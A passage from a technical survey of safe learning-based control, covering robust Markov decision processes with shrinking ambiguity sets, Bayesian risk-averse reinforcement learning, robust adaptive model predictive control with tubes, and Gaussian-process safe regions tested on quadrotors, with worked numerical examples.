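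$$|V_r - V_n| \le \frac{\Delta_r + \gamma M \Delta_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

Swapping one model for another changes the immediate reward by at most $\Delta_r$ and the discounted expected value of the next state by at most $\gamma M\Delta_P$. The same error can recur at every later step, which multiplies the bound by $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $M = 10$. If $\Delta_r = 0$ and $\Delta_P = 0.1$, the bound is 9, which guarantees almost nothing. With $\Delta_P = 0.01$, it is 0.9. For the slipping robot, $\Delta_P = 0.1$ means knowing the slip rate to within ±0.05, because an error in the slip rate changes the probability of not slipping by the same amount, and the two errors add up. If the true rate is 0.2, a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±0.05 requires about 250 observations. Reaching $\Delta_P = 0.01$ requires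 about 25,000 for every state and action. The bound is weaker over a longer horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even $\Delta_P = 0.01$ gives a bound of 99, when the maximum value is 100.

With a finite list of models, the set eventually jumps to a single model, and the gap drops to zero instead of approaching it slowly. But the bound compares two ways of planning, and both may be wrong. The gap is also exactly zero if the agent has committed to the wrong prototype.

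### When the agent removes the true model

Suppose the robot's true slip rate is 0.5. It has a 1 in 64 chance of taking its first six steps without a slip and committing to 0.1. If it then slips on eight of its next 16 steps, Bayes' rule, still applied to both candidates, gives the rate of 0.1 a probability below 1 per cent. The set does not change, because the contraction rule only removes models. The nominal planner would switch back at this point, but the robot will always plan for one slip in ten, despite the evidence against that rate.

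An earlier version of Choi and Li's rule let the agent commit to the most probable prototype on the whole list, so a later commitment could bring back a removed model. The current version gives up this option so that the sets stay nested, which simplifies the convergence proof.

Under that proof's assumption that each set converges to the true prototype, the robust and nominal planners agree after some finite time, and both use the true prototype at every location. The rule itself does not guarantee this convergence. Since a removed model never returns, the probability that a set still contains the true prototype cannot rise over time. It starts at 1, so it could stay there only if the agent never removed the true prototype in any possible run. With fixed thresholds and noisy observations, a misleading start like the robot's is always possible.

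The rule keeps the true prototype with high probability if the observation model is correct. The agent removes the true prototype only if its belief in that prototype falls to $m = \max(\varepsilon_{\text{prune}}, 1-\rho_{\text{lock}})$ or lower. With $K$ equally likely prototypes, Ville's inequality, a standard result on likelihood ratios, bounds the chance of this ever happening by $Km$. For three prototypes and $m = 0.01$, the bound is 3 per cent per location. Across 12 locations, the chance of at least one wrong removal is at most 36 per cent, and usually lower.

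This probability matters for safety because the robust value is guaranteed to be a lower bound only when every location retains its true prototype. Choi and Li's guarantee for the policy's expected value therefore holds with probability at least $1-\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the probability that at least one location has lost its true prototype. They do not calculate $\delta_t$ from the thresholds. The guarantee is also weaker than those for hard limits in control, because it applies to expected value and so allows individual exposures.

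### Letting caution fade without removing models

An agent could instead rebuild its set from its current belief in every planning round, so that it can readmit a model it once excluded. Petrik and Russell, in *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019), build such a set from a fixed batch of data by looking for the smallest region around the average model that holds a chosen share of the posterior, for example 90 per cent. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) updates intervals for the transition probabilities as data arrive and computes robust policies from them. The intervals can also adapt to a changing environment.

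Derman and colleagues were early in doing this online, but their set contains every distribution within a fixed distance of the posterior average, so it moves without shrinking. They kept the distance fixed because optimising it again after every update would have taken too much computation. Their method also includes an exploration bonus that does shrink, with its square roughly proportional to one over the number of visits to a state and action. Their version for neural networks fixes the set altogether and keeps only the bonus. In one test, a simulated rover had to cross a grid with a small chance of failure at each step. A robust agent without the bonus never reached the goal, even when that chance was only 0.005. With the bonus, the robust agent reached the goal and coped better with higher failure rates than agents trained without robustness. The fixed distance protects against later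 changes in the environment, but it also leaves some excess caution however much data the agent gathers.

In *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations*, Wang and Zhou (2023) replace the ambiguity set with a full posterior over the transition probabilities for each state and action. The agent updates this posterior by counting the observed transitions. The Bellman equation then uses a measure of risk over the posterior instead of the minimum over a set. This measure can be either the value at risk, a level that the outcome falls below with a chosen probability $\alpha$, or the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of the posterior.

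With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the value at risk, the slipping robot plans for a slip rate that it believes the true rate has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. If it starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it plans for a rate of 0.90. It then becomes less cautious without removing any model, as the planned rate falls to 0.42 after two slips in 10 steps, 0.26 after 20 in 100, and 0.22 after 200 in 1,000.

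A misleading start does less lasting damage here. After six steps without a slip, this robot plans for a slip rate of 0.28, which is too low if the true rate is 0.5. After eight slips in the next 16 steps, it is back at 0.50, while the robot that committed still plans for 0.1. However, the guarantee at any given moment is weaker, because the value at risk ignores how bad things are in the worst tenth of the posterior, whereas a set-based agent gives each model full weight until removing it.

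Wang and Zhou prove that the gap between a policy's risk-averse value and its true value shrinks at least as fast as $O^{-1/3}$, where $O$ is the smallest number of observations of any state-action pair the policy uses, so eight times as much data halves the bound. The constants are too large for practical use. For 11 states, $\alpha = 0.2$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards up to 1, the bound falls below 1 only after nearly 70 trillion observations of each pair.

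In their setting, the data come from a policy that the agent doesn't control. If that policy tries some action only a few times, the posterior for it never narrows and the agent stays cautious about it. The learned values converge to the true optimum only with unlimited data on every state and action. In simulations of a coin-guessing game and a warehouse, the method overtook two robust learners with fixed ambiguity sets as data arrived. It earned slightly less on average than a learner that averaged over the posterior, but its earnings varied less. When Wang and Zhou instead trained all the methods on a small fixed dataset and then made demand at the warehouse worse than expected, the fixed-set learners did better.

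Later work lets the agent collect its own data. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2025) has the agent explore by drawing models at random from its posterior, and proves that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also updates the posterior between planning stages, and adds a second risk measure for the randomness of the transitions themselves. This second measure would still apply if the agent knew the true model.

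### Starting from every possible distribution

The methods above need a list of candidates or a prior. Aigner, Bärmann and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization over Time*, need only a finite list of scenarios, such as possible levels of traffic, and start from the set of all distributions over them. The first decision therefore guards against the single worst scenario. After each round the agent sees which scenario occurred. In one version of the method, the new set contains every distribution within a distance

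$$\epsilon_t = \sqrt{\frac{2|S|\log(2/\delta_t)}{t}}, \qquad \delta_t = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 t^2},$$

of the observed frequencies, where $|S|$ is the number of scenarios. The set at round $t$ misses the truth with probability at most $\delta_t$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$ over all rounds, so the truth lies in every set at once with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Covering all rounds makes the sets wider. With five scenarios and $\delta = 0.05$, the distance is 1.16 after 100 rounds and 0.15 after 10,000. If the agent needed coverage in only one chosen round, the distances would be 0.61 and 0.06. Since no two distributions are more than 1.41 apart, the agent can rule out very little in its first 100 rounds. But covering all rounds also lets it safely discard any distribution that lies outside any earlier set, because the guarantee covers the intersection of the sets.

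Solving the robust problem exactly in every round can be slow, so Aigner and colleagues approximate it. They move the assumed distribution a small step in the direction that hurts the current decision most, bring it back into the current set if necessary, and then choose the best decision for that distribution. They prove that the average regret falls at least as fast as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. The benchmark is the worst-case value of the exact robust solution for each round's set, so an agent that exactly matched an extremely cautious robust planner would have no regret. A separate theorem shows that the exact robust solutions approach the best decision under the true distribution, but it gives no rate.

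Both results assume that each round's scenario is drawn independently of the agent's earlier decisions. In a Markov decision process, however, the agent's actions determine which states it visits, and so which transition probabilities it learns about. A cautious agent may rarely visit the states where its ambiguity set is still wide.

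## Robust adaptive model predictive control

Some limits, such as the maximum temperature of a tank, must hold at every step and not just on average. Robust adaptive MPC handles them by replanning at each step with the latest set $\Theta_t$ from set-membership estimation.

Planning is difficult because uncertainty compounds over the length of a plan. At $x = 1$ with $a$ in [0, 1], the tank's safe input of −0.1 can lead to any state between −0.2 and 1. The rest of the plan has to be safe from every state in that interval, and each of those states leads to a further interval. Control engineers call this sequence of sets a tube. It contains the states that the system might reach, unlike the tube of Bertsekas and Rhodes, which contained the states from which a controller could stay safe.

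### Building the tube

If the controller fixes every input at −0.1 in advance, the tank's tube widens at each step, from [−0.2, 1] to [−0.4, 1] to [−0.6, 1]. To prevent this, the controller plans with feedback. It sets $u = Kx + v$, where the gain $K$ is fixed and the planner chooses only $v$. With $K = -0.5$ the tank follows

$$x_{t+1} = (a - 0.5)\,x_t + v_t + w_t .$$

For any $a$ in [0, 1], the factor $a - 0.5$ at least halves the distance between two possible states. With $v = 0.4$, the first input is still −0.1, but the tube now stays at [−0.2, 1] for a plan of any length.

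Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer, in *Robust MPC with recursive model update*, write the general conditions for a tube $X_0, X_1, \dots, X_N$ as follows, for a system whose matrices $A(\theta)$ and $B(\theta)$ depend linearly on the unknown parameters, apart from a known constant part:

$$x_t \in X_0,$$
$$A(\theta)x + B(\theta)(Kx + v_k) + w \in X_{k+1} \quad \text{for all } x \in X_k,\ \theta \in \Theta_t,\ w \in W,$$
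$$(x, Kx + v_k) \in Z \quad \text{for all } x \in X_k .$$

$Z$ is the set of permitted combinations of state and input. The middle line is the inclusion condition, and it covers infinitely many combinations of state, parameter and disturbance. Lorenzen and colleagues reduce it to a finite list. For the disturbance, they compute in advance how far it can push the state towards each face of the next section. For the states, they check only the corners of $X_k$, which is enough because the next state depends linearly on the current one. The worst parameter is the solution of a linear program, and they use duality to replace that program with extra variables and linear constraints. The controller then has to solve a quadratic program (a quadratic cost with linear constraints), which standard software does quickly.

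The tube also determines how far the plan has to stay from the limits. Each section has a centre $z_k$ and a size $\alpha_k$, so $X_k = z_k + \alpha_k X$ for some basic shape $X$. If the original limits are $Fx + Gu \le 1$, the tightened ones are

$$(F + GK)z_k + Gv_k + \alpha_k \bar f \le 1,$$

where $\bar f$ measures how far the basic shape extends towards each limit. In the tank, the section [−0.2, 1] has its centre at 0.4, which is 0.6 below the limit. After the two observations that narrowed $a$ to [0.45, 0.52], the controller can use $v = 0.88$. The tube is then [0.73, 1], and the margin falls to 0.135. It can't fall below 0.1, because the disturbance remains.

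A plan covers only $N$ steps, so its last section must lie in a terminal set. From any state in that set, the feedback $u = Kx$ alone must keep the system within its limits forever, for every model in the starting set $\Theta_0$. For the tank, [−1, 1] is such a set because the feedback at least halves the state and the disturbance adds at most 0.1, so the next state lies within ±0.6.

### Why the next problem always has a solution

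Suppose the tank's controller plans three steps from $x = 1$, with $v = 0.4$ at each. It applies the first input, $x$ falls to 0.45, and the set for $a$ shrinks to [0.45, 0.65]. The controller must then find a new three-step plan. One candidate drops the first step of the old plan and adds $v = 0$ at the end, which gives $v = 0.4, 0.4, 0$.

This shifted plan is certain to work. The state 0.45 lies in the old tube's section for this step, because the true $a$ was in the old set and the disturbance stayed within its bound. The remaining sections satisfied the inclusion condition for every $a$ in [0, 1], so they also satisfy it for every $a$ in [0.45, 0.65]. The added step starts inside the terminal set, where the feedback alone is safe. The same argument applies at every later step, so if the first problem has a solution, they all do, a property called recursive feasibility. The controller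 can usually improve on the shifted plan. Here that plan would apply an input of 0.175, while the new set allows inputs up to 0.61.

The middle part of the argument works only if the sets are nested. Suppose the controller has planned with $v = 0.88$ for $a$ in [0.45, 0.52], and a new estimate then raises the upper end to 0.6. The old plan could now take the state from $x = 1$ to 1.08, so the new set rules out the plan the controller was relying on.

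Köhler, Kötting and colleagues (2019), in *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems*, prove a version of the result that also covers nonlinear systems. They require nested uncertainty sets that contain the true parameters, and they also require monotone predictions, meaning that shrinking the set of starting states or parameters must never enlarge the predicted set. Exact predictions are always monotone, but the approximations used to compute a tube with less computation may not be.

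In *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (Köhler, Andina and colleagues, 2019), the controller builds its tube around the trajectory predicted by the model at the centre of the parameter set. When the set shrinks, its centre moves and the whole tube moves with it. To keep the new tube inside the old one, Köhler and colleagues use cubes for the parameter set and limit how far the centre may move in one update. Their proof does not cover boxes with unequal sides, which would often fit the data better.

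### Stability, and a cost based on one estimate

Recursive feasibility keeps the tank below its limit but allows it to wander anywhere underneath. Designers usually also want the state to approach a target, which the theory places at zero. Because of the disturbance the state cannot settle there exactly, so they prove input-to-state stability instead. Under the feedback $u = -0.5x$, for instance, the tank satisfies

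$$|x_t| \le 0.5^t\,|x_0| + 0.2$$

for every $a$ in [0, 1]. The effect of the starting state fades, and the disturbances can keep the state at most 0.2 away from the target. In the bound that Lu and colleagues prove for their adaptive controller, there is a third term, which depends on the largest error so far in the controller's parameter estimate.

The controller keeps a single estimated model $\hat\theta_t$ alongside the set $\Theta_t$. Many schemes enforce the limits for every model in $\Theta_t$ but minimise the cost predicted by $\hat\theta_t$ alone, so the resulting policy is not, strictly speaking, robust. A wrong estimate can make the controller perform badly but cannot make it break a limit.

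Suppose the tank is at $x = 1$, the target is 0.5, the set for $a$ is [0.4, 0.9], and the estimate of $a$ equals its true value, 0.5. To minimise the worst-case distance from the target, the controller would plan for the middle of the set and apply −0.15, which brings the tank to 0.35 on average. If it uses the estimate instead, it applies 0 and the tank reaches 0.5 on average. The second input is also safe, since even $a = 0.9$ with the largest disturbance brings the tank only to 1.

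There is a mathematical reason as well. Lorenzen and colleagues used a worst-case cost in an earlier version, and could then bound the final state only in terms of the assumed disturbance set $W$. With a point estimate, they prove a bound that depends on the disturbances that really occur. For some constant $C$,

$$\sum_{t \le T} |x_t|^2 \le C\Big(\sum_{t \le T} |w_t|^2 + |x_0|^2 + |\theta^* - \hat\theta_0|^2\Big).$$

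The initial error of the estimate enters this sum only once. After each observation, the controller corrects $\hat\theta$ in proportion to its prediction error, a rule called least mean squares. With a small enough step size, a prediction error larger than the disturbance always brings the estimate closer to the true value. The initial error therefore limits the total of all such prediction errors. If the squared disturbances have a finite sum, the state converges to zero, even if the estimate never becomes exact.

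### What each design gains and gives up

An earlier design by Aswani, Gonzalez, Sastry and Tomlin (2013) uses a fixed model to enforce the limits and a learned model to predict the cost. Safety doesn't depend on the learned model, so that model needs no error bound and a designer can use almost any learning method. But the safety margins never shrink. With this design, the tank's controller would always apply −0.1 at $x = 1$, while one that shrinks its uncertainty set can apply 0.38 after two observations. A controller that used only its best estimate of 0.485 would apply 0.415, and the tank could then reach 1.015.

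The literature disagrees about whether the fixed-model design guarantees the limits. Lu and colleagues write that it cannot because it relies on a nominal model, while Köhler and colleagues describe it as using a fixed uncertainty description that does guarantee them. Both can be right, because the guarantee depends on whether the designer surrounds the model with an error bound that covers the true system.

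The designs that do shrink their safety margins differ mainly in the shape of the tube. Lorenzen and colleagues use homothetic tubes, in which every section is a shifted and scaled copy of one basic shape. Lu and colleagues let each face move separately, so a section can become long in one direction and thin in another. They also enlarge the terminal set as the parameter set shrinks, which lets the controller find a plan from more states. Lorenzen and colleagues compute their terminal set once, for the whole initial parameter set.

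Köhler and colleagues describe the size of the tube by a single number $s$, which follows

$$s_{k+1} = (\rho + \eta L)\,s_k + \eta\, g_k + \bar d .$$

Here $\rho$ is the factor by which the feedback shrinks deviations under the central model, $\eta$ is the width of the parameter set, and $\bar d$ is the effect of the disturbance. $L$ and $g_k$ measure how strongly a parameter error affects the next state. Learning reduces $\eta$, which lowers both the growth factor and the amount added at each step.

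The comparison of the tubes used a simulated mass on a spring, with unknown stiffness and damping, and a 14-step plan. A smaller tube at the end of the plan means less caution.

| Tube | Variables to optimise | Inequalities | Final size of tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homothetic | 18,173 | 18,228 | 0.75 |
| Faces move separately (a 2019 version) | 266 | 1,092 | 0.83 |
| Single number | 30 | 1,092 | 0.87 |
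| Single number, simplified formula | 30 | 336 | 2.48 |
| No uncertainty | 14 | 84 | – |

The single-number tube is 16 per cent larger than the homothetic one but needs about 600 times fewer variables. The simplified formula needs fewer inequalities but makes the tube almost three times as large. The number of inequalities for the single-number tube roughly doubles with each additional unknown parameter, so this example would need about 258,000 inequalities with ten unknowns instead of two.

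In the same example, the mass had to move back and forth between positions 0 and 1 while staying between −0.1 and 1.1. The adaptive controller tracked these targets much more closely than a robust controller with a fixed set. Updating the set added only about 2 per cent to the computing time, so robustness accounts for most of that time.

Lu and colleagues tested their design on a system with two state variables and three unknown parameters, and it met all its limits in every simulation. It took 0.307 seconds to compute, compared with 0.318 for the homothetic design, so the more flexible shape added no computing time here. Both times include setting up the optimisation problem, which took longer than solving it. A third of a second is acceptable for a slow process such as heating a building, but too long for a drone that has to react within milliseconds.

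For nonlinear systems the shape of the tube matters even more. Earlier schemes by Guay and co-authors bounded the tube's growth using the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between any two states. If that factor exceeds 1, the bound grows exponentially along the plan. Köhler and colleagues instead measure distances in a way that accounts for the feedback, so that the predicted deviations shrink. In a simulated example, both controllers could find a plan from roughly 80 per cent of the permitted states when planning 16 steps ahead. At 20 steps the newer method could do so from 84 per cent of the states and the older one from 27 per cent, and at 25 steps from 88 and 0 per cent.

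In the same example, 40 steps of learning shrank the parameter set to about 2.5 per cent of its initial width and cut the final size of the tube by more than 55 per cent. The tube shrank less because it also has to allow for the disturbance.

### Getting the starting set from data

All these guarantees assume that the designer knows a set $\Theta_0$ that contains the true parameters. Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, construct this set from data. Their method first runs the system under an exploratory controller and fits a model by regularised least squares, which adds a small penalty on large parameters. After $k$ observations, the estimation error is at most

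$$\bar\epsilon_k = \frac{\sqrt{\gamma}\,\|\theta^*\| + \sigma\sqrt{\ell_k}}{\sqrt{c\,(k-1) + \gamma}}$$

with high probability. Here $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty, $\sigma$ the scale of the disturbance, $c$ depends on how strongly the data vary, and $\ell_k$ grows only logarithmically. The bound holds after a finite number of steps that the designer can compute, and earlier theory mostly described what happens in the limit.

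The controller puts a box around the parameter estimate, intersects it with all earlier boxes so that the sets stay nested, and plans with a homothetic tube as before. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the boxes contain the true parameters at every step from the moment the controller takes over. When they do, the shifted-plan argument still holds, so the controller always finds a plan and never violates a constraint. If it can't find a plan, some box must have excluded the true parameters. The controller then follows the rest of its last valid plan, and after that uses only the feedback, but without a guarantee.

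The method replaces one assumption with several weaker ones. The formula contains $\|\theta^*\|$, the size of the true parameters, so the designer needs an upper bound on it. The guarantee also does not cover the exploratory phase. For an unstable system, Lei and colleagues suggest collecting several short runs and resetting the system between them, which is possible in a laboratory but not in flight. The designer still has to know a bound on the disturbance, and with that bound, set membership could also use the same data to produce a starting set that is certain to contain the true parameters. The advantage of least squares is that it gives an explicit formula for the error bound.

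If the disturbance has no bound, a finite tube can't contain every possible trajectory, and no controller can guarantee a hard limit on the state. Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Bounds of Learning-based Linear MPC With Input Constraints*, therefore enforce limits only on the input. Their controller needs no starting set, terminal set or safe initial feedback. It plans with its current least-squares estimate and adds a little random input to keep learning. When the predicted cost becomes too high, it switches to a simpler rule that pushes the state towards zero as hard as the input limit allows. They prove that, after some finite time, the state's distance from zero at each step is at most a constant plus a term that fades, with probability at least $1 - 3\delta$.

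This works only for systems whose state does not grow without input, so Lei and colleagues require the norm of the matrix $A$ to be at most 1. The restriction comes from the input limit. If the tank had $a = 1.5$ and the input could not exceed 1 in magnitude, full cooling from $x = 3$ would still lead to 3.5, and the temperature would keep rising. The controller also has no uncertainty set, so it plans no more cautiously after ten observations than after ten thousand.

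### What the designer still has to supply

The schemes that guarantee the state stays within its limits need a model that is linear in its unknown parameters, a bound on the disturbance, and an initial parameter set that contains the true values. They also need a feedback $K$ that is safe for every model in that set, a terminal set, and an initial state from which a first plan is feasible. Lorenzen and colleagues acknowledge that requiring such a feedback is restrictive compared with classical adaptive control, which can start without one, but argue that it is generally unavoidable if an unstable system must respect state limits from the beginning.

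These requirements conflict, because a wider starting set is more likely to contain the truth but makes it harder to find one feedback that suits all its members. In the mass-on-a-spring example, the condition that Köhler and colleagues use to verify the terminal set requires a certain sum to be at most 1. The sum was 0.99, and the check would have failed if the disturbance bound had been a fifth larger. For their nonlinear example, they had to start with both parameters known to within about 2 per cent, mainly because a similar condition was so conservative.

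In some cases no suitable feedback exists. Suppose the tank follows $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + bu_t + w_t$, and the designer does not know whether $b$ is 1 or −1 because the heater may be wired backwards. At $x = 1$ the controller needs $bu \le -0.3$ to stay within the limit, and no input achieves this for both signs. Starting from $x = 0$ would be safe, since an input of 0.3 leads to a state between 0.2 and 0.4 if $b = 1$ and between −0.4 and −0.2 if $b = -1$, which would also reveal the sign. But a controller of the kind described here could not start even from there, because no single $K$ stabilises both models and its plan does not account for what the first step would reveal.

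## Learning unknown forces and enlarging the safe region

The controllers in the previous section use a model whose form is known, with only a few unknown numbers. The problem is harder for a drone flying close to the ground, because the air pushes on it in a way that changes with height and speed, and its designer may have no formula for that push. The unknown is then a function $d(x)$, the acceleration that the model leaves out at each state $x$. Measurements at a few states give no information about $d$ elsewhere unless the designer assumes that $d$ has similar values at similar states.

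### An interval for the force at every state

Gaussian process regression turns that assumption into error bars. Before any data arrive, it treats the values of $d$ at any group of states as jointly normally distributed. A function $k(x, x')$, the kernel, sets how strongly the values at two states are correlated, usually less the further apart they are. If the agent has measured the values $y$ at some states, the mean and variance at any state $x$ become

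$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_x .$$

Here $K$ holds the kernel values between the measured states, $k_x$ holds those between $x$ and the measured states, and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. These formulas assume a prior mean of zero.

For example, suppose $d$ depends only on height and has a standard deviation of 1 m/s² before any data. The agent uses the common bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 0.5 m and takes one measurement at a height of 1 m, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². Before the measurement, the 95 per cent interval for $d$ is ±1.96 m/s² at every height. Afterwards, it is ±0.20 m/s² around the new mean at 1 m, ±0.94 at 1.25 m, ±1.56 at 1.5 m and ±1.94 at 2 m, so it stays wide at heights far from where the drone has flown.

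Fisac and colleagues build their uncertainty set from such intervals. They obtain each measurement by subtracting the acceleration that the known model predicts from the one they observe, and at every state they keep the disturbances

$$\hat D(x) = [\mu(x) - z\sigma(x),\ \mu(x) + z\sigma(x)],$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent. This probability applies to each state separately, so the chance that the intervals are right everywhere at once can be much lower. The width also depends only on where the agent has measured, and not on what it found there. A surprising reading moves the interval but doesn't widen it until the agent refits the kernel's settings.

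### Computing where safety can be kept

The framework then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the interval $\hat D(x)$ at every point of a grid of states.
2. Find the states from which some controller can respect the limits forever, whatever disturbances within the intervals occur, and the safest action at each state.
3. Let any learning algorithm act freely inside this region, and apply the safest action instead whenever the state reaches the boundary.
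4. After collecting a batch of data, refit the Gaussian process and start again.

The second step is a game between the controller and an adversary that picks the disturbances. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from the nearest limit, counted as negative beyond it. The safety value $V(x)$ is the smallest such distance over the whole future when the controller acts as well as possible and the adversary as badly as the intervals allow. To approximate it, the computer starts with $V = l$ and repeats, for a short time step $\tau$,

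$$V(x) \leftarrow \min\Big\{\, l(x),\ \max_u \min_{d \in \hat D(x)} V\big(x + \tau f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\},$$

where $f$ is the rate at which the state changes. As the time step shrinks, this becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which gives the method its usual name, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It is the continuous-time relative of the backward calculation that Bertsekas and Rhodes described in 1971. The safe region contains all states with $V(x) \ge 0$.

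Suppose a drone at full thrust can accelerate upwards at 5 m/s², apart from the unknown force, and the ground is the only obstacle. If that force can accelerate the drone downwards by up to $D$, a drone falling at speed $v$ needs up to $v^2/(2(5 - D))$ metres to stop. At a height of 0.5 m and a speed of 2 m/s, an interval of ±1.5 m/s² for the unknown force gives a worst-case stopping distance of 0.57 m, so $V = -0.07$ and the state is outside the safe region. If data narrow the interval to ±0.3 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance falls to 0.43 m. The drone would then stop at least 7 cm above the ground, so the same state is inside the safe region.

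If each new interval lies within the old one, every safe state stays safe, and some other states become safe because the adversary has fewer options. But Gaussian process intervals do not always lie within the earlier ones, because their centres move as data arrive, so recomputing can also shrink the safe region.

Fisac and colleagues prove that the drone stays safe if the intervals are correct along one contour of $V$, for instance all the states with $V = 0.1$ m, even if they are wrong elsewhere, provided that the drone starts above that contour and applies the safest action when it reaches it. The drone would have to cross the contour to hit the ground, and the safest action keeps $V$ from falling there. However, it is unknown which contour, if any, has correct intervals.

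### Checking the intervals between updates

Recomputing the safe region can take seconds or minutes, and the drone keeps flying on the old one in the meantime. Fisac and colleagues therefore add a faster check. After each new measurement, the controller updates the Gaussian process and computes the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies in the interval used for the safe region:

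$$\lambda(x) = P\big(d(x) \in \hat D(x) \mid \text{all data so far}\big).$$

If $\lambda(x)$ falls to or below a chosen threshold $\lambda_0$, the controller overrides the learner, even if the drone is far from the boundary. The learner regains control when this probability rises back above $\lambda_0$, for example because the drone has moved to where the model fits better.

Suppose the safe region assumes a force of $0 \pm 0.98$ m/s², based on a standard deviation of 0.5, and new measurements move the mean to 0.8. If the standard deviation stays at 0.5, the probability that the force lies in the old interval drops from 0.95 to 0.64, which would trigger an override at a probability threshold of 0.8. Fisac and colleagues also kept the old standard deviation in their flights, so they left out the small gain in certainty from the latest data.

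The check ensures, with a probability of at least $\lambda(x)$, that the safest action keeps $V$ from falling at the current moment, but it doesn't guarantee safety for the rest of the flight. Fisac and colleagues also derive a global version, which estimates the probability that the intervals are correct along an entire contour. But the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points at once, which is few for a whole contour, and the computation was slow to run in flight.

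The designer has to balance the probability chosen for the intervals and the threshold $\lambda_0$. A higher probability widens the intervals and can leave a small or even empty safe region. A threshold close to that probability makes the controller intervene after minor deviations, while a low threshold lets the drone fly further on a model that may be wrong.

### Three quadrotor experiments

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on small quadrotors in a room with a motion-capture system. An on-board controller stabilised sideways motion, so the safety analysis needed only two state variables, height and vertical speed. The quadrotors had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the gains of the height controller during flight.

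In the first experiment, the drone started in mid-air with all the learner's weights at zero, and was supposed to alternate between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The interval was fixed at ±1.5 m/s² everywhere. The learner first let the drone fall. At the boundary of the safe region, the safety controller applied full thrust and stopped the drone just above the floor. It intervened repeatedly until the learner managed to make the drone climb, after about 40 seconds. By 60 seconds the drone roughly followed its target, with overrides only during steep descents. The overrides also slowed learning, because this algorithm learns little from commands that are not its own.

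The second experiment began with hand-tuned gains and the same ±1.5 m/s² interval, but this time the drone updated its intervals. It took about 2 seconds to compute new ones from the first 10 seconds of data. The resulting safe region was too large because it was based on too few measurements. The drone soon measured forces near the edges of the new intervals, and the online check repeatedly kept it away from the ground. After 20 seconds of data, the drone computed a third region, which was smaller than the second but larger than the first. It then resumed its task and needed no further overrides for low confidence. Its whole path, including the part flown under the overly large region, lay inside the last region it computed. This is evidence that the check worked, although the last region is itself an estimate.

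In the third experiment, a lighter drone followed a slow wave-like path with an interval of ±2 m/s², and the safe region stayed fixed. After about 45 seconds, the experimenters switched on a fan on the floor that blew at the drone from the side. Holding its position used some of the drone's control authority, which disturbed its height, most strongly near the ground. Without the online check, the drone hit the floor several times. With the check, it detected the mismatch, turned back and avoided the affected area for the rest of the flight. Fisac and colleagues show only one trajectory for each condition, so the experiment demonstrates that the check can prevent a crash but does not measure how often it would.

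### What other Gaussian process methods guarantee

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies a Gaussian process to a different unknown: the performance $f(a)$ of a controller with parameters $a$. Each experiment runs the system with one setting and measures the result. The algorithm may only try settings with $f(a)$ above a safety threshold $h$. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, describe how it expands the set of permitted settings. For each setting, it intersects all the confidence intervals so far and takes the lower end $\ell_t(a)$. If $f$ cannot change faster than a known rate $L$, then every setting $a'$ with

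$$\ell_t(a) - L\,|a - a'| \ge h$$

for some permitted $a$ is also safe.

For example, suppose $h = 0$, $L = 2$, and a tested gain of 1 has a lower bound of 0.6. Then all gains from 0.7 to 1.3 are safe. If another test raises the lower bound to 0.8, the safe range grows to 0.6 to 1.4. SafeOpt next tries the most uncertain of the safe settings that could be the best or could enlarge the safe set.

SafeOpt's claim is that, with high probability, every setting it tries performs above the threshold. The claim does not cover individual states during an experiment unless the performance measure includes them. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Learnable Safety Measure* that safety in such methods depends only on the parameters, and that one experiment does not affect the safety of the next. These methods are therefore hard to apply when a setting is safe in some states and dangerous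 in others.

Two later methods, both summarised in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), worked directly with the system's states. In 2017 Berkenkamp and colleagues based safety on stability. They looked for states at which a measure similar to energy keeps falling under every plausible model, so that the system returns to its target. They guaranteed both safety and eventual performance, but the guarantees require a grid over the states and someone to reset the system at every time step. In 2018 Koller and colleagues used model predictive control (MPC) with a backup policy that can take over if exploration becomes unsafe. Their method guarantees safety, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a near-optimal policy.

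Heim and colleagues' algorithm uses no model of the dynamics. It learns to estimate how many actions at each state would still allow the system to avoid failure, and prefers actions that will probably leave enough of these options open. In simulations this greatly reduced the number of failures, but safety is guaranteed only once the estimate has converged. They recommend the algorithm for systems where failures are undesirable but not critical.

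### Successors since 2025

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for resets. Its uncertainty set contains every function that has stayed within the Gaussian process bounds at all updates so far, so the sets are nested. The agent follows only plans that respect all limits and end in a known safe region under every function in the set. At least one of these functions must also predict that the plan passes through a state where the model is still uncertain. The agent then either reaches such a state and takes a useful measurement, or ends up somewhere else, in which case the deviation shows where the model was wrong.

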